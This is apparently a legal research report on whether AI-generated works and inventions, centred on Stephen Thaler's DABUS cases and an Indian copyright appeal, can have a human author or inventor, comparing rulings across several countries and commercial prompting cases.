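In his American application, Thaler named the "Creativity Machine" as author, described the picture as "Created autonomously by machine" and claimed the copyright as the machine's owner. The U.S. Copyright Office refused to register the picture on 12 August 2019 because no human had created it. Thaler twice asked the Office to reconsider, each time agreeing that the picture "lacks traditional human authorship" but arguing that the law did not require it. The Office's Review Board gave the final refusal on 14 February 2022.

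He then sued, and on 18 August 2023 Judge Beryl Howell of the federal district court in Washington ruled for the Office, calling human authorship "a bedrock requirement of copyright". The appendix to Abbott's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, filed in October 2025, reprints her opinion. Thaler appealed to the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit, where three judges upheld her decision on 18 March 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, with Millett (2025) writing for the court.

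Thaler finally asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case. The government waived its right to respond, but the Court requested a response anyway, as the Solicitor General acknowledged in a letter asking for more time (Sauer, 2025). SCOTUSblog lists the case for the justices' private conference of 27 February 2026. On 2 March the Court declined to hear it, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Supreme Court Denies Review Thaler v Perlmutter 2026* (2026).

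That refusal ended Thaler's challenge and left Millett's ruling in place, but it does not mean the justices agreed with her. The Supreme Court chooses most of its cases, and declining one sets no precedent, so another American appeals court could still decide the question differently. In practice the effect is national, because a single Copyright Office applies its human-authorship rule to applications from the whole country.

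### Two machines and two accounts

Thaler credited the Creativity Machine on the American form and DABUS on the Indian one. AI Law Wiki treats these as two names for one system, but neither American opinion mentions DABUS, and Pandit's order does not mention the Creativity Machine. They may be the same system, or one may have grown out of the other. If they are different, one of Thaler's forms credits the wrong machine, even though he says he wants the register to be accurate. Kaurav could fairly ask him to explain, especially before allowing a remark that DABUS generated the picture.

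In the Indian form, Thaler stated that he first published the picture in the United States in 2016, but the Indian Copyright Office's order doesn't give the date it was made. The American opinions give neither date. Millett's opinion says Thaler applied on 19 May 2019, but his lawyer, Abbott, gives 3 November 2018, as does the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*. The application date doesn't seem to matter, but the 2016 publication affects whether Indian law protects the picture at all.

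Thaler has also described his role in different ways. He told the American Office that the machine had worked autonomously. In the case before Howell, he said that he had "provided instructions and directed his AI", that he controlled it entirely and that it operated only at his direction. Howell disregarded this because it contradicted what Thaler had told the Office, and a court reviewing an agency's decision ordinarily considers only the facts the agency had. In India he again stressed the machine's autonomy, though he disclosed the photographs, word lists and descriptions he had supplied.

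The Registrar's lawyers could use the American statements against Thaler. If he controlled the system entirely, Pandit's finding that he caused the picture looks stronger, and he comes closer to having the "creative control" that Pandit requires at paragraph 127. Abbott's petition also treats it as undisputed that the picture "owes its origin" to Thaler, and Pandit uses nearly the same words at paragraph 104 to describe the person who causes a work to be created. Thaler will need an answer to these quotations, but Kaurav should not decide the appeal on them, because lawyers often argue in the alternative and in America Thaler needed some human link to the picture.

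### Why the appeal court required a human author

The American Copyright Act of 1976 does not define "author". Millett worked out its meaning from seven features of the statute, most of which have some counterpart in India:

| American rule | What Millett drew from it | Closest Indian rule | Does the point carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright belongs to the author from the start | An author must be able to own property | Section 17 makes the author first owner, with exceptions | Mostly |
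| Copyright lasts for the author's life plus 70 years | A machine has no life to measure | Section 22 uses life plus sixty years | Yes, but it also counts against companies |
| An author's family can inherit the right to end a transfer | A machine has no spouse or heirs | No close equivalent | No |
| A transfer needs the owner's signature | A machine cannot sign | Section 19 requires a signed assignment | Yes |
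| Unpublished works qualify whatever the author's nationality or domicile | A machine has neither | Section 13(2) refers to citizenship and domicile | Yes, though a company can have a domicile |
| Joint authors must intend to merge their contributions | A machine intends nothing | Joint authorship requires collaboration | Only weakly |
| Machines appear as things that people own, use and repair | Machines are tools | Section 2(d)(vi) distinguishes the computer from the person | Yes, and more clearly |

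Millett concluded that the provisions fit together only if authors are human. She did not hold that every author must satisfy every provision, since authors can be childless and some have been unable to own property. Her argument is therefore harder to defeat than the Indian Office's objection of 7 May, which relied on two provisions.

In India, though, the argument leads to a slightly different conclusion. A company can own property, sign through its officers and have a domicile, so most of the rows support Hariharan's milder version of the structural argument, which excludes DABUS but not companies. Singhal argues in *Can the Indian Copyright Act Accommodate Fully Autonomous AI Generated Output?* that the Act is "fundamentally human-centric". That may fairly describe most of its provisions, but it is too broad as a rule about every author.

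Millett also relied on history. In 1966 the American Office told Congress that the crucial question about computer-made works was whether they were basically of human authorship. Its 1973 practice manual required a work to owe its origin to "a human agent". Congress then set up a commission on new technology, which concluded that a computer was "an inert instrument" like a camera or a typewriter. Millett inferred that Congress accepted this understanding when it used the word "author" in 1976.

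The commission published that conclusion in 1978, two years after the statute, but Millett found nothing different in the records of its earlier meetings. Abbott (2026), in *Reply Brief in Support of Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, objects that Congress's silence does not show agreement with an agency's manual. Either way, this part of the reasoning has no force in India, because Parliament addressed computer-generated works in 1994 and specified who their author is.

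### The machine as an employee

In America, Thaler also argued that he owned the picture because the Creativity Machine was his employee for the limited purpose of the "work made for hire" rule. Under that rule, when an employee makes a work as part of a job, the employer "is considered the author", so companies and governments can be authors.

Millett answered that a human being must create the work first, and the law then immediately transfers authorship to the employer. She relied heavily on the word "considered". If Congress had wanted non-human entities to be authors in the full sense, she reasoned, it would have written that employers "are the author". Howell had noted that the definition refers to "his or her employment" and, for commissioned works, to a signed agreement, neither of which applies to a machine.

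Abbott found a weakness in the argument about "considered". The American Act defines a "United States work" partly by whether its authors are "legal entities" with headquarters in the country, so it calls organisations authors without using the word "considered". But a machine is not a legal entity either. His other example is less convincing. The Act defines an anonymous work as one on which "no natural person is identified as author". This ordinarily means that the author's name does not appear, but Abbott reads it as covering works that have no human author.

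Very little of this matters in India, where employment normally affects who owns a work, not who its author is. For films, the Indian Act says that "author" "means" the producer, and does not use a word like "considered". Thaler can fairly say that India recognises corporate authors more openly than the United States does, but that does not help a machine without legal personality.

### Lucky photographs and a clap of thunder

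The strongest argument in Abbott's petition concerns accidents. He cites *Alfred Bell v. Catalda*, a 1951 appeal about copies of paintings. The judge said that a copyist's bad eyesight, or a shock from a clap of thunder, might produce an unintended variation, and that the copyist "may adopt it as his and copyright it". Photographers also have copyright in lucky shots. Abbott argues that if Thaler took photographs at random all day, he would be the author of every one, so it is inconsistent to deny him copyright when he runs an AI system all day.

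In *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition*, Sauer, Shumate and colleagues (2026) reply that nobody in the photography cases had named the camera as the author. This defeats the claim Thaler actually made, but it does not explain why a person needs more control over an AI system than over a camera pointed at random to be an author. They could say that a photographer at least chooses where to stand and when to press the shutter. But the accident cases show that an author need not foresee every detail.

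They also point to a different author from the one Thaler wants recognised in India. The copyist and the photographer are people who adopt an unplanned result as their own. By analogy, the author of this picture is Thaler, as Pandit found, not the system whose output surprised him.

Thaler asked the American courts to recognise him as the author because he had made and used the machine. Howell held that he had given up this argument by not making it to the Copyright Office. On appeal, he answered her in a single sentence of his opening brief. Millett considered that too little to preserve the argument, so she did not decide it. In India, Pandit was ready to accept Thaler as the author, but Thaler refused.

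Thaler would probably have lost the argument in America anyway. According to Sauer and colleagues, the Office asks whether a person had "ultimate creative control", and Thaler's account of how the picture emerged suggests that he did not. That outcome is only probable, though short summaries of the case tend to treat the question as settled. Crouch (2026), in *Government Urges Supreme Court to Deny AI Copyright Case*, notes that the government narrowed the dispute to whether the Office could refuse an image "for which no human author had been identified", and left harder questions about people working with AI for later. The Delhi appeal depends on which person, if any, caused the picture, and no American judge answered that.

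Abbott also relied on the property rule that the owner of a thing owns what it produces, quoting a sixth-century Irish king's judgment that "to every cow belongs her calf, therefore to every book belongs its copy". Sauer and colleagues respond that owning the machine might give Thaler the physical copies it makes, but American law treats owning a copy as separate from owning the copyright. Their answer applies equally to his Delhi appeal.

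### What the Indian clause changes

American copyright covers "original works of authorship". A work with no human author falls outside the statute, so anyone may copy it. In India, under section 2(d)(vi), the author of a computer-generated work is the person who causes it to be created. Pandit could therefore agree with the American courts that a machine cannot be an author and still find that the picture has one.

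Abbott's reply brief unintentionally supports that approach. He cites the British clause to show that other countries protect AI-generated works. The clause does show that protection is possible, but it protects a work by naming a person as its author, which is what Pandit offered and Thaler refused.

The clause is the main reason the two decisions reached opposite results, but the decision-makers also had different evidence. The American Office decided the case on the basis that no human being had contributed anything creative, while Pandit knew what material Thaler had supplied. With that information, an American official might have asked whether any of Thaler's own expression survived in the picture.

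The American rulings could hurt Thaler most if Kaurav reopens the question of originality. Howell described human creativity as indispensable to copyright, "even as that human creativity is channeled through new tools". The Registrar's lawyers could combine that with *Modak* to argue that the picture is unoriginal because nobody exercised judgment over it. Kaurav should be slow to accept this argument, because Howell was interpreting a statute that protects only works of "authorship" and provides no author for computer-generated works.

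### Could the American result limit protection in India?

The picture is also a foreign work, so its protection in India depends on section 40, which allows the Act to be extended to foreign works, and on the International Copyright Order made under that section. Pandit cites neither and assumes the Act applies.

A lack of copyright in the United States should not by itself prevent copyright in India. Both countries belong to the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, which makes protection in one member country independent of protection in the country of origin. But under the treaty, unless a country's legislation provides otherwise, it protects a foreign work for no longer than the country of origin does. An Indian court would apply these principles through the Act and the International Copyright Order, so Kaurav would need to check the order's exact terms.

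If the order limits the Indian term to the American one, the Registrar's lawyers could argue that a picture with no copyright in the United States has a term of zero there, and therefore in India too. Thaler could reply that a limit on duration compares two periods of protection and does not determine whether protection exists. He could add that the American courts never decided whether the picture would have copyright if he were its author. If he is the author, the American term would be his life plus seventy years, ten years longer than the Indian term, so the limit would have no effect.

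Thaler can use the point about his own authorship only if he accepts the role that Pandit offered him. If he insists that DABUS is the author, he has to answer two American rulings that a picture whose only author is a machine has no copyright. His date of first publication would also have to withstand challenge, because copyright in an unpublished picture would depend on the author's citizenship or domicile, or on whatever the order provides for foreign authors, and DABUS has no citizenship or domicile.

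## What do the patent cases on DABUS add?

Thaler's patent appeal reached the Delhi High Court before his copyright appeal did. Justice Jyoti Singh issued notice in the patent appeal on 30 July 2026, almost four months before Kaurav did in the copyright appeal. Both appeals raise the questions of whether "person" can cover software and how a machine's owner gets title to what it produces, so a ruling from Singh could influence Kaurav. But inventorship in patent law depends on who devised the invention, and the Patents Act, 1970 has no equivalent of section 2(d)(vi) of the Copyright Act. A court could therefore deny Thaler a patent while accepting that he is the author of the picture.

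### The food container in Delhi

The invention is a food or drink container with a fractal wall, whose pits and bulges let several containers lock together. Thaler applied in India on 5 May 2020 and named DABUS as the inventor. The Indian Patent Office (2026) refused the application on 15 April, in an order by Assistant Controller Neeraj Kumar Meena. He gave three grounds, which he summarises at paragraph 36:

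1. The nine surviving claims lacked an inventive step. An earlier document already showed cylindrical containers with matching surfaces that engaged each other, and Thaler had no test data showing that a fractal surface worked better.
2. DABUS could not be the "true and first inventor".
3. Thaler had not filed a valid declaration of inventorship or proof of right, meaning documents that trace the right to apply from the inventor to the applicant.

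The first ground has nothing to do with AI and is enough to defeat the application, so Singh could dismiss the appeal on it and leave the status of DABUS undecided. But in the copyright case, Pandit found the picture original, which makes the dispute over authorship harder to avoid.

*India’s Patent Office Rejects AI as Inventor in Landmark DABUS Decision* (2026), from the European Commission's IP Helpdesk, reports that the refusal is described as India's first substantive decision on AI inventorship. Singh gave the Patent Office six weeks to reply and listed the case for 18 September, according to Intepat's *USPTO AI-Assisted Inventorship Guidance vs India’s DABUS Position* (2026). No ruling seems to have followed by early December.

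### Who is the "true and first inventor"?

Section 2(1)(y) of the Patents Act defines "true and first inventor" only by excluding the first importer of an invention into India and anyone to whom the invention was first communicated from abroad. According to Thyagarajan, Thaler argues that these are the only exclusions and that nothing in the Act expressly requires an inventor to be a natural person.

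Thaler is right that the clause does not exclude machines. It rejects an old English rule that treated a person who brought an invention into the country as its inventor, but excluding importers does not mean that everything else qualifies. Section 6 is more of a problem for him, because it allows an application by a "person claiming to be the true and first inventor", by that person's assignee, or by the legal representative of a dead inventor. DABUS is not obviously a person, and Thaler does not claim to be the inventor.

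Meena quotes the words "person claiming to be" at paragraph 10.1 but leaves them out when he returns to section 6 at paragraph 19. There he argues from the structure of the section, which assumes an inventor who can hold rights, assign them and have a representative after death. That argument is sound, but an argument from the omitted words would have been simpler and harder to answer.

Meena's treatment of "person" could help the Registrar of Copyrights because it answers Thaler's argument from the General Clauses Act's definition of the word, which Pandit left unanswered. At paragraph 23, Meena reasons that the definition goes beyond human beings only for entities "capable of legal recognition". He adds that such entities exist only because a statute recognises them, but the idol cases contradict this.

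Two other parts of the refusal are weaker. Meena spends much of paragraph 23 defining "natural person", although the Act's provisions on who may apply use the word "person". At paragraph 10.5 he argues that because the law judges inventive step from the perspective of a skilled person, the inventive act must come from a human mind. But the skilled person is an imaginary reader whom examiners use to decide what was obvious, which does not establish who made the invention. SpicyIP's *The Inventor is still Human* (2026) warns that this reasoning could also count against people who invent with the help of AI.

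Borthakur (2026) calls the refusal "doctrinally defensible" but thinks it exposes patent law's human-centred assumptions. That seems fair, because the refusal does not depend on Meena's weaker points.

### Title from a machine

At the hearing in March 2026, Thaler's patent agent said that an AI system could sign the proof of right if necessary (paragraph 22). In the copyright case, Thaler accepted that DABUS cannot assign anything. The Registrar's lawyers could fairly ask him which position is true. Thaler had made a claim similar to his agent's to Rosen (2025), in *Another Courtroom Loss for AI Creations, as “Automatoners” Prevail Again*, saying that DABUS has "a neural fingerprint" more sophisticated than a signature. A fingerprint might identify the machine that produced a document, but an assignment also requires a party who owns something and can agree to give it up.

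Thaler also relied on owning the source code and the computer, and on paying to run them. Meena answered that owning a machine gives no right to its inventions unless a legally recognised inventor has assigned them. Thaler's copyright claim faces the same objection unless he is the author himself.

Thaler has also used policy documents inconsistently. In the patent case, he cited a 2021 parliamentary committee report that recommended a new category of rights for AI-related inventions. SpicyIP quotes the committee as saying that the Patents Act and the Copyright Act "are not well equipped" for inventorship, authorship and ownership by AI. In the copyright case, he relied on a minister's description of the existing law as "well-equipped" to protect AI-generated works. He could respond that the minister spoke later and about protection in general, but the committee's report suggests that naming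 an AI system as author would require an amendment.

### What the British courts decided

The UK Supreme Court ruled against Thaler on 20 December 2023. Britain's Patents Act 1977 defines an inventor as the "actual deviser of the invention" and requires an applicant to identify the "person or persons" he believes to be the inventor. The judges held that DABUS was not a person and that owning it did not entitle Thaler to its inventions. Insurance Journal (2023) reported that the court did not address whether advances made by an autonomous machine should be patentable.

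Lord Kitchin, who gave the court's reasons, stressed that Thaler had never claimed to be an inventor who used DABUS as a sophisticated tool. If he had, Kitchin wrote, the outcome "might well have been different". Two days later, Thaler filed a form naming himself as the inventor for a related application. He attached a statement that DABUS had conceived the invention and that he was not an inventor "under traditional criteria".

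The High Court of Justice rejected that attempt in *Stephen Thaler v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2025). Deputy Judge Michael Tappin held on 1 September that the form was "obviously defective", because Thaler's own statement identified DABUS as the actual deviser. Tappin accepted that the British office would have raised no objection if Thaler had named himself and not mentioned DABUS. He suggested that the law might need to require disclosure of AI-generated inventions, but said that was not a matter for him.

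Thaler's arguments in this case are awkward for him in Delhi. He submitted that a person might be the inventor because he had "caused the system to generate the invention". In his later request to appeal, his lawyers described the inventor as "the person who caused something" new to be made. This is very close to the test that the Indian Parliament wrote into section 2(d)(vi) of the Copyright Act, and to Pandit's finding that Thaler caused the picture. In a second judgment of the same title on 21 November 2025, the High Court of Justice refused permission to appeal because the causal argument had no real prospect of success under the British statute, which is about devising. Thaler could still ask the Court of Appeal for permission.

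The British papers also show why Thaler's link to the picture may be stronger than his link to the container. In those papers, he said that a person might qualify as an inventor by "skilfully selecting data to provide to a machine", but that DABUS had received only general training, with no special data relevant to the inventions. He had supplied his own photographs and curated text to the system that generated the picture, though perhaps not with this picture in mind.

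The patent cases also bear on whether DABUS and the Creativity Machine are the same system. In July 2019, Thaler claimed the British patents "by ownership of the creativity machine DABUS", which suggests that the names overlap. However, Rosen calls the Creativity Machine DABUS's predecessor.

### America, Australia and Japan

In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit relied on a definition of "inventor" as the "individual" who invented or discovered something, and held that an individual is a human being. The Indian statutes use the wider word "person", so the American ruling is better evidence of a general trend than of what "person" means in Indian law.

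In November 2025 the American patent office issued guidance that, according to Intepat, applies the ordinary test of conception to inventions made with AI. An inventor must have formed a "definite and permanent idea" of the complete invention in his or her mind. Thaler would have great difficulty meeting that test for the picture, but section 2(d)(vi) does not require him to have had the picture in mind.

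Thaler won once in Australia, in 2021, when Justice Jonathan Beach held that an AI system could be an inventor. Beach reasoned that "inventor" means something that invents, as "computer" means something that computes, and that the Australian Act did not limit the word to human beings. The patent would go to Thaler, who was a person and could derive title from owning DABUS. ThePrint quotes Beach as asking, "we are both created and create. Why cannot our own creations also create?"

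Australia's Full Federal Court reversed that decision in 2022. It held that the right to a patent must start with a human inventor before it can pass to anyone else. According to SpicyIP, it also rejected Thaler's comparison of himself to the owner of a tree, who owns its fruit. Managing IP's *Australia’s top court kills DABUS and landmark AI inventor ruling* reports that the country's highest court then ended the application.

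Even if Beach's judgment had not been overturned, it would be of limited use to Thaler in the copyright appeal. It depended on separating the inventor, which could be a thing, from the person who received the patent. Section 2(d)(vi) rules out that separation by defining the author as a "person".

Japan's Intellectual Property High Court (2025) held on 30 January that Japanese law allows no patent at all for an invention that AI made autonomously. Article 29(1) of the Patent Act gives the right to a patent to a "person that invents", who must be able to hold rights. Article 35(3) lets an employer receive the right instead, but only for an invention by an employee, who is human. The Act also requires the inventor's "shimei", a human being's full name, whereas an applicant may instead give a "meishō", the name of a legal person.

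Thaler argued that nobody had AI inventions in mind when the Act was passed, so its failure to mention them should not exclude them. The judges replied that a patent is a right created by statute, and that the absence of a prohibition does not create such a right. They left any change to the legislature. Japan's Supreme Court dismissed Thaler's final appeal on 4 March 2026, according to SOFTIC, a Japanese centre for software information.

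This reasoning applies partly in India. Copyright there is also created by statute, so Thaler cannot rely on the absence of a prohibition to make DABUS an author or himself its successor. But the Copyright Act does address computer-generated works.

### The Swiss ruling and the South African grant

The best support in patent law for Pandit's approach is a ruling by Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court on 26 June 2025. According to the High Court of Justice's summary, the Swiss court found that Thaler was an inventor because he had influenced DABUS through data and training and had recognised its output as an invention. Pandit relied on similar acts when he held that Thaler caused the picture, though he did not mention that Thaler had recognised the output. He did note that DABUS had not decided to publish the picture, so Thaler probably selected it.

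The Swiss judges credited Thaler, as the German court had done, and neither decision supports naming DABUS.

South Africa granted a patent naming DABUS as the inventor, but its patent office does not examine applications in substance. The grant shows that the application passed formal checks, and no South African judge had to decide what "inventor" means. SpicyIP counts applications in 18 jurisdictions and names South Africa as the only one to grant a patent without an amendment. Rosen says that Saudi Arabia also recognised DABUS, but neither SpicyIP nor ThePrint lists a grant there.

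These decisions are also poor evidence that DABUS works as Thaler describes, so Kaurav should not treat them as proof of its autonomy, however many there are. Kitchin wrote that nobody had investigated whether DABUS created the inventions, and the Japanese court noted that the point was not in dispute.

### How the two Delhi appeals could differ

| | Patent appeal | Copyright appeal |
|---|---|---|
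| Whom the statute credits | The "true and first inventor" | "The person who causes the work to be created" |
| When the right arises | When the office grants a patent | When the work is created |
| Quality of the result | Meena found no inventive step | Pandit found the picture original |
| Thaler's role | Owner of the machine, with no title from an inventor | The person who caused the picture |

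Singh could hold that DABUS is not a person and that no human devised the container, so it cannot be patented. Kaurav could agree that DABUS is not a person but still find copyright in the picture because Thaler caused it to be created. The two rulings would be consistent, even though Thaler says his machine worked autonomously both times.

A win for Thaler before Singh would not necessarily carry over to the copyright appeal either. Singh might follow reasoning like Beach's and read "inventor" as a word that can describe a thing. Section 6 would make that reading difficult, and even if she adopted it, it would not decide what "person" means in section 2(d)(vi). She might instead let Thaler name himself as inventor, as the Swiss and German courts did. That would tend to support Pandit's finding that Thaler is the author.

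The judges would contradict each other more directly if they disagreed on whether the General Clauses Act's definition of "person" includes software. That definition applies to both the Patents Act and the Copyright Act unless the context requires otherwise. If Singh rules on it first, Kaurav would ordinarily follow her unless he found a reason in the Copyright Act to read the word differently.

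## Does the Registrar's test work for people who use commercial AI tools?

Thaler built DABUS, supplied its material and started the process that produced the picture. A customer of a commercial image generator usually only starts the process, because a company built the system and trained it on material the customer never sees. At paragraph 107 of the Indian Copyright Office's order, Pandit credited Thaler with six acts "taken cumulatively", so Pandit did not have to decide which of them would have been enough alone.

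At paragraph 23 of his order, the Registrar declined to rule on every form of AI-assisted creation, because human involvement "may vary materially" between systems and works. But if Kaurav adopts the same test, the Office will have to apply it to many people whose situation is nothing like Thaler's. A week after the order, Patel (2026) wrote in *India's DABUS copyright test may not work for everyday AI users* that it offers a workable route to copyright for someone as involved as Thaler. Businesses that use other companies' tools still don't know when prompting, selecting and editing amount to authorship.

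Paragraph 98 is the most useful part of the order for people who use commercial AI tools. Pandit requires a "legally sufficient connection" between a person's acts and the particular work, and says that owning, designing or developing a system is not enough. That tends to favour the customer who asked for a particular picture over the developer, who did not know about it. In paragraph 131, he also calls AI software "an advanced computational tool" and says that what people create by deploying it is eligible for copyright. He was answering Thaler's argument about the minister's statement, so the remark was made in passing, but applicants will probably quote it.

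The phrase "legally sufficient" doesn't specify how much is enough, and the order supports two answers. Under an initiation reading, based on paragraphs 98 and 108, the author is whoever started the process and did something specific to this work. Under a control reading, based on paragraph 127, that person must also have exercised creative control. The table applies both readings to five cases.

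| Case | Author on the initiation reading | Author on the control reading | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| A café owner types one line and uses the first picture | The café owner | Probably nobody | Whether one sentence is a sufficient connection |
| An artist revises his prompts hundreds of times and picks one result | The artist | Probably the artist | How much control prompts give |
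| A photographer has software restyle his own photograph | The photographer | Probably the photographer | How much of the new picture's look has to come from him |
| A publisher's AI agent makes an illustrated book from a brief goal | The employee who set the goal, or the publisher | Probably nobody | Whether a goal for a book is specific to each picture in it, and whether a company can be the author |
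| A tool's developer and its user both claim a picture | The user | The user or nobody, unless the tool is a narrow one | How to weigh the developer's configuration against the user's instructions |

### One sentence

Suppose Leela, who runs a café in Pune, types "a tiger drinking tea on a railway platform, in watercolour" into an image generator and puts the first result on her menu. She started the process and wrote the prompt specifically for this picture. The wording of section 2(d)(vi) fits her fairly well, since she caused the picture to be created by having software make it.

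Her creative control was slight. She chose the subject, the setting and the medium, but the software determined the tiger's posture, the light and everything else on the platform. If paragraph 127 sets a real requirement, she probably fails it. The developer fails it too, so the picture would have no author.

Anyone who excludes Leela has to explain why Thaler qualifies. Leela asked for a tiger, whereas Thaler gave DABUS no text prompt and says he determined neither the picture's elements nor their arrangement. He did write brief descriptions linking his photographs with words, but he may not have prepared that material with this picture in mind. Building the system is not enough under paragraph 98.

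Leela's picture must also be original. Unlike the person Pandit describes at paragraph 47, she curated no inputs and did not change the settings. If paragraph 47 lists requirements, her picture is unprotected. But Pandit seems to have been describing an example that qualifies, and he does not say what happens when someone does less. If Kaurav looks only at the finished picture, as Pandit does at paragraph 43, a detailed watercolour of a tiger would probably count as original.

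Gedela's order on the Suno song, the nearest thing to an Indian ruling on a commercial tool, would leave Leela's copyright just as uncertain.

### Hundreds of prompts

The leading American case on prompting is *Allen v. Perlmutter*. In 2022 Jason Allen used Midjourney, a commercial image generator, to produce a set of pictures and chose his favourite. He retouched it in Photoshop and enlarged it with other software. The result, "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial", won an art competition at the Colorado State Fair. Allen told the American Copyright Office that he had entered revisions and prompts "at least 624 times", but he declined to disclose the prompts, citing confidentiality, according to Reed Smith's *How to navigate the distinction between AI generated material and AI assistive*.

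The American Office was willing to register his edits if he gave up any claim to the image Midjourney had produced. He declined, so the Office refused registration for the second time in September 2023, and he sued. According to The Fashion Law's *A Running List of U.S. Copyright Decisions on AI Works* (2026), he argued in August 2025 that his prompts had shaped the picture's genre, tone, style and composition, making him an author in the way that posing Oscar Wilde had made Sarony one.

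The U.S. Copyright Office replied in January 2026 in *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). It says that Allen supplied ideas through his prompts and then chose among the results, and that neither made him the author, however much effort he put in. It argues that he did not control the picture's expressive elements, and that Midjourney's own documentation shows prompts could not control them. It also argues that he cannot adopt expression he did not author. That is hard to reconcile with the old American case about the copyist startled by thunder, who could adopt the accidental result as his own.

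The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had already concluded that prompts alone do not give users of generally available tools enough control to make them authors of the output, though it accepted that this could change as the technology did. People who put their own drawings or photographs into a tool keep their rights in whatever parts of them can still be perceived in the output. They can also claim copyright in what they add or arrange afterwards.

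Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) described Allen's case as pending on 28 May. McBrayer, another law firm, expected a ruling in the second or third quarter of the year, but none seems to have been issued by early December, so no American court has decided whether prompting can count as authorship. The position that law firms often describe as settled is the Copyright Office's.

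In India, Allen would have a stronger claim to authorship than Thaler. He started the process, all his prompts were for this picture, and he chose the result. He did not build Midjourney, but paragraph 98 makes that largely irrelevant. The American objection that he supplied only ideas is weaker under section 2(d)(vi), because authorship there depends on who caused the work to be created, not on who composed its expression. The objection could still matter when deciding whether the work is original.

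Allen's count of 624 prompts is weaker evidence of authorship than it looks. Pressing "try again" 624 times is hard work, but Naolekar held in *Modak* that effort does not earn copyright. A single three-hundred-word prompt that places every figure and describes the light may contain far more choices. The creator of "Tung Tung Sahur", an internet character that looks like a cartoon stick, used seven prompts, and *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports a legal fight over who, if anyone, owns it. Any cutoff between seven and 624 prompts would be hard to defend. A court would do better to read the prompts and see which choices are visible in the picture, but that is difficult in Allen's case because he has kept his prompts secret.

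How much control a user has also depends on the software. Image generators now follow long instructions much more closely than Midjourney did in 2022, and many let users edit one part of a picture without changing the rest. Under a strict control test, the same prompts might make Allen an author with this year's model but not with the one he used. An Indian court applying that test would need evidence about each version of each tool, whereas under the initiation reading the answer is the same for all of them.

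### The Chinese decisions

Chinese courts have been more willing to treat users as authors. In *Li v. Liu*, decided in November 2023, Li had made a picture of a young woman with Stable Diffusion, another image generator, and Liu had published it online without permission. The Beijing Internet Court held that copyright protected the picture and that Liu had infringed it. Li had written the prompts, set the parameters and adjusted both until he was satisfied. The court treated those choices as his intellectual contribution and the software as his tool. Andres Guadamuz, a British academic quoted in The Fashion Law, warned that other courts could easily reverse or ignore the ruling.

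Two later decisions from Jiangsu province show how much depends on evidence. A court in Changshu protected a picture of a heart-shaped balloon that the plaintiff had made with Midjourney, revising the prompts and then altering the result in Photoshop. A court in Zhangjiagang refused to protect Midjourney pictures of a butterfly-shaped children's chair. The plaintiff could not reproduce the images or show how they had developed, and the judges found too little creative input in the prompts.

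Chinese law has no equivalent of section 2(d)(vi), so these courts had to find the user's own intellectual contribution in the picture. The decisions are therefore weak guides to who "causes" a work in India, but they are more useful on originality, because their test is close to the skill and judgment test in *Modak*. The chair case also suggests that an Indian applicant should keep a record of prompts and rejected versions, whichever reading of section 2(d)(vi) Kaurav prefers.

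### A restyled photograph

Ankit Sahni, Thaler's lead counsel, has himself used an AI painting app, RAGHAV, to make a picture called "Suryast". He photographed a sunset over a building, then gave the app his photograph, Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, and a number that set how strongly to apply the painting's style to the photograph. ThePrint says that Sahni created RAGHAV, while Managing IP's *Why there’s hope for AI users after Midjourney ruling* calls him its owner. But to make this picture, he did only what any customer of a similar app would do.

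Sahni would probably be the author under Pandit's test. He started the process, chose the style and supplied a photograph specifically for this picture. The photograph is more closely connected to the picture than Thaler's general training material was to his. Sahni also has a fair claim to creative control, because the composition came from his photograph.

The strength of the style complicates this. Holland & Knight (2023), an American law firm, imagined Sahni setting it to 1 on a scale from 1 to 1,000. The output would be almost exactly his photograph, and he could claim all of it, but there would hardly be a new work to protect. At 1,000 the picture would plainly be new, though much less of it would be his. Pandit's test does not establish where on the scale Sahni's claim to the new picture would fail, if it ever would.

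This matters less than it seems, because Sahni is the author of the photograph under section 2(d)(iv) whatever is decided about "Suryast". Anyone who copied "Suryast" would probably also copy the photograph's arrangement of the building and the sunset, so Sahni could sue over the photograph instead. A user who starts with words has no similar work to sue over.

### What happened to RAGHAV's registrations

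Sahni filed two Indian applications for "Suryast" in 2020. The Fashion Law reports that the Indian Office rejected the one naming RAGHAV as sole author but granted the one naming Sahni and RAGHAV as co-authors. The rejected application was much closer to Thaler's, so the Office's treatment of RAGHAV supports him even less than the registration alone suggests.

Accounts of what followed differ, mainly because the Office's next letter is usually called a "withdrawal notice", which sounds as if the registration ended. The sequence seems to be this:

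1. In November 2020 the Office registered the picture as number A-135120/2020, according to a court filing by CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic.
2. In November 2021 it issued the notice. SpicyIP's *Ankit Sahni’s AI “Co-authored” Artwork Denied Registration by US* (2023) says that the notice asked for information about RAGHAV's legal status and cited the clauses on artists and computer-generated works.
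3. In December 2021 Sahni replied that the Office had no power to cancel the registration. Managing IP later reported that it had "kept quiet" since.
4. In December 2023 the registration was still on the Office's website, and SpicyIP published a snapshot of it.

In its filing, CIPPIC calls the Indian status "unclear", partly because the picture still appeared in the records. CIPPIC is Sahni's opponent and had reason to report any cancellation. It seems the Office threatened to withdraw the registration but had not done so by the end of 2023, and no later cancellation is known.

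Sahni seems to be right about the Office's powers. Section 49 of the Act lets the Registrar correct errors in the register, but section 50 lets the High Court remove an entry that should not be there, if the Registrar or an aggrieved person applies. Pandit's ruling that an AI system cannot be an author would give him good grounds to apply. Until someone does, an AI system apparently remains listed as an author in the register.

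Canada registered the picture on 1 December 2021 as number 1188619, again with Sahni and RAGHAV as co-authors, according to CIPPIC. The Canadian office does little to check such claims before registering them, so the registration is weak evidence of what Canadian law allows. CIPPIC has challenged it in court, describing Sahni's work as a "merely mechanical exercise" of putting two images into a system that returned one. The challenge appears to be undecided. Sahni already has the Canadian registration and is defending it, although ThePrint writes that he is now pursuing one.

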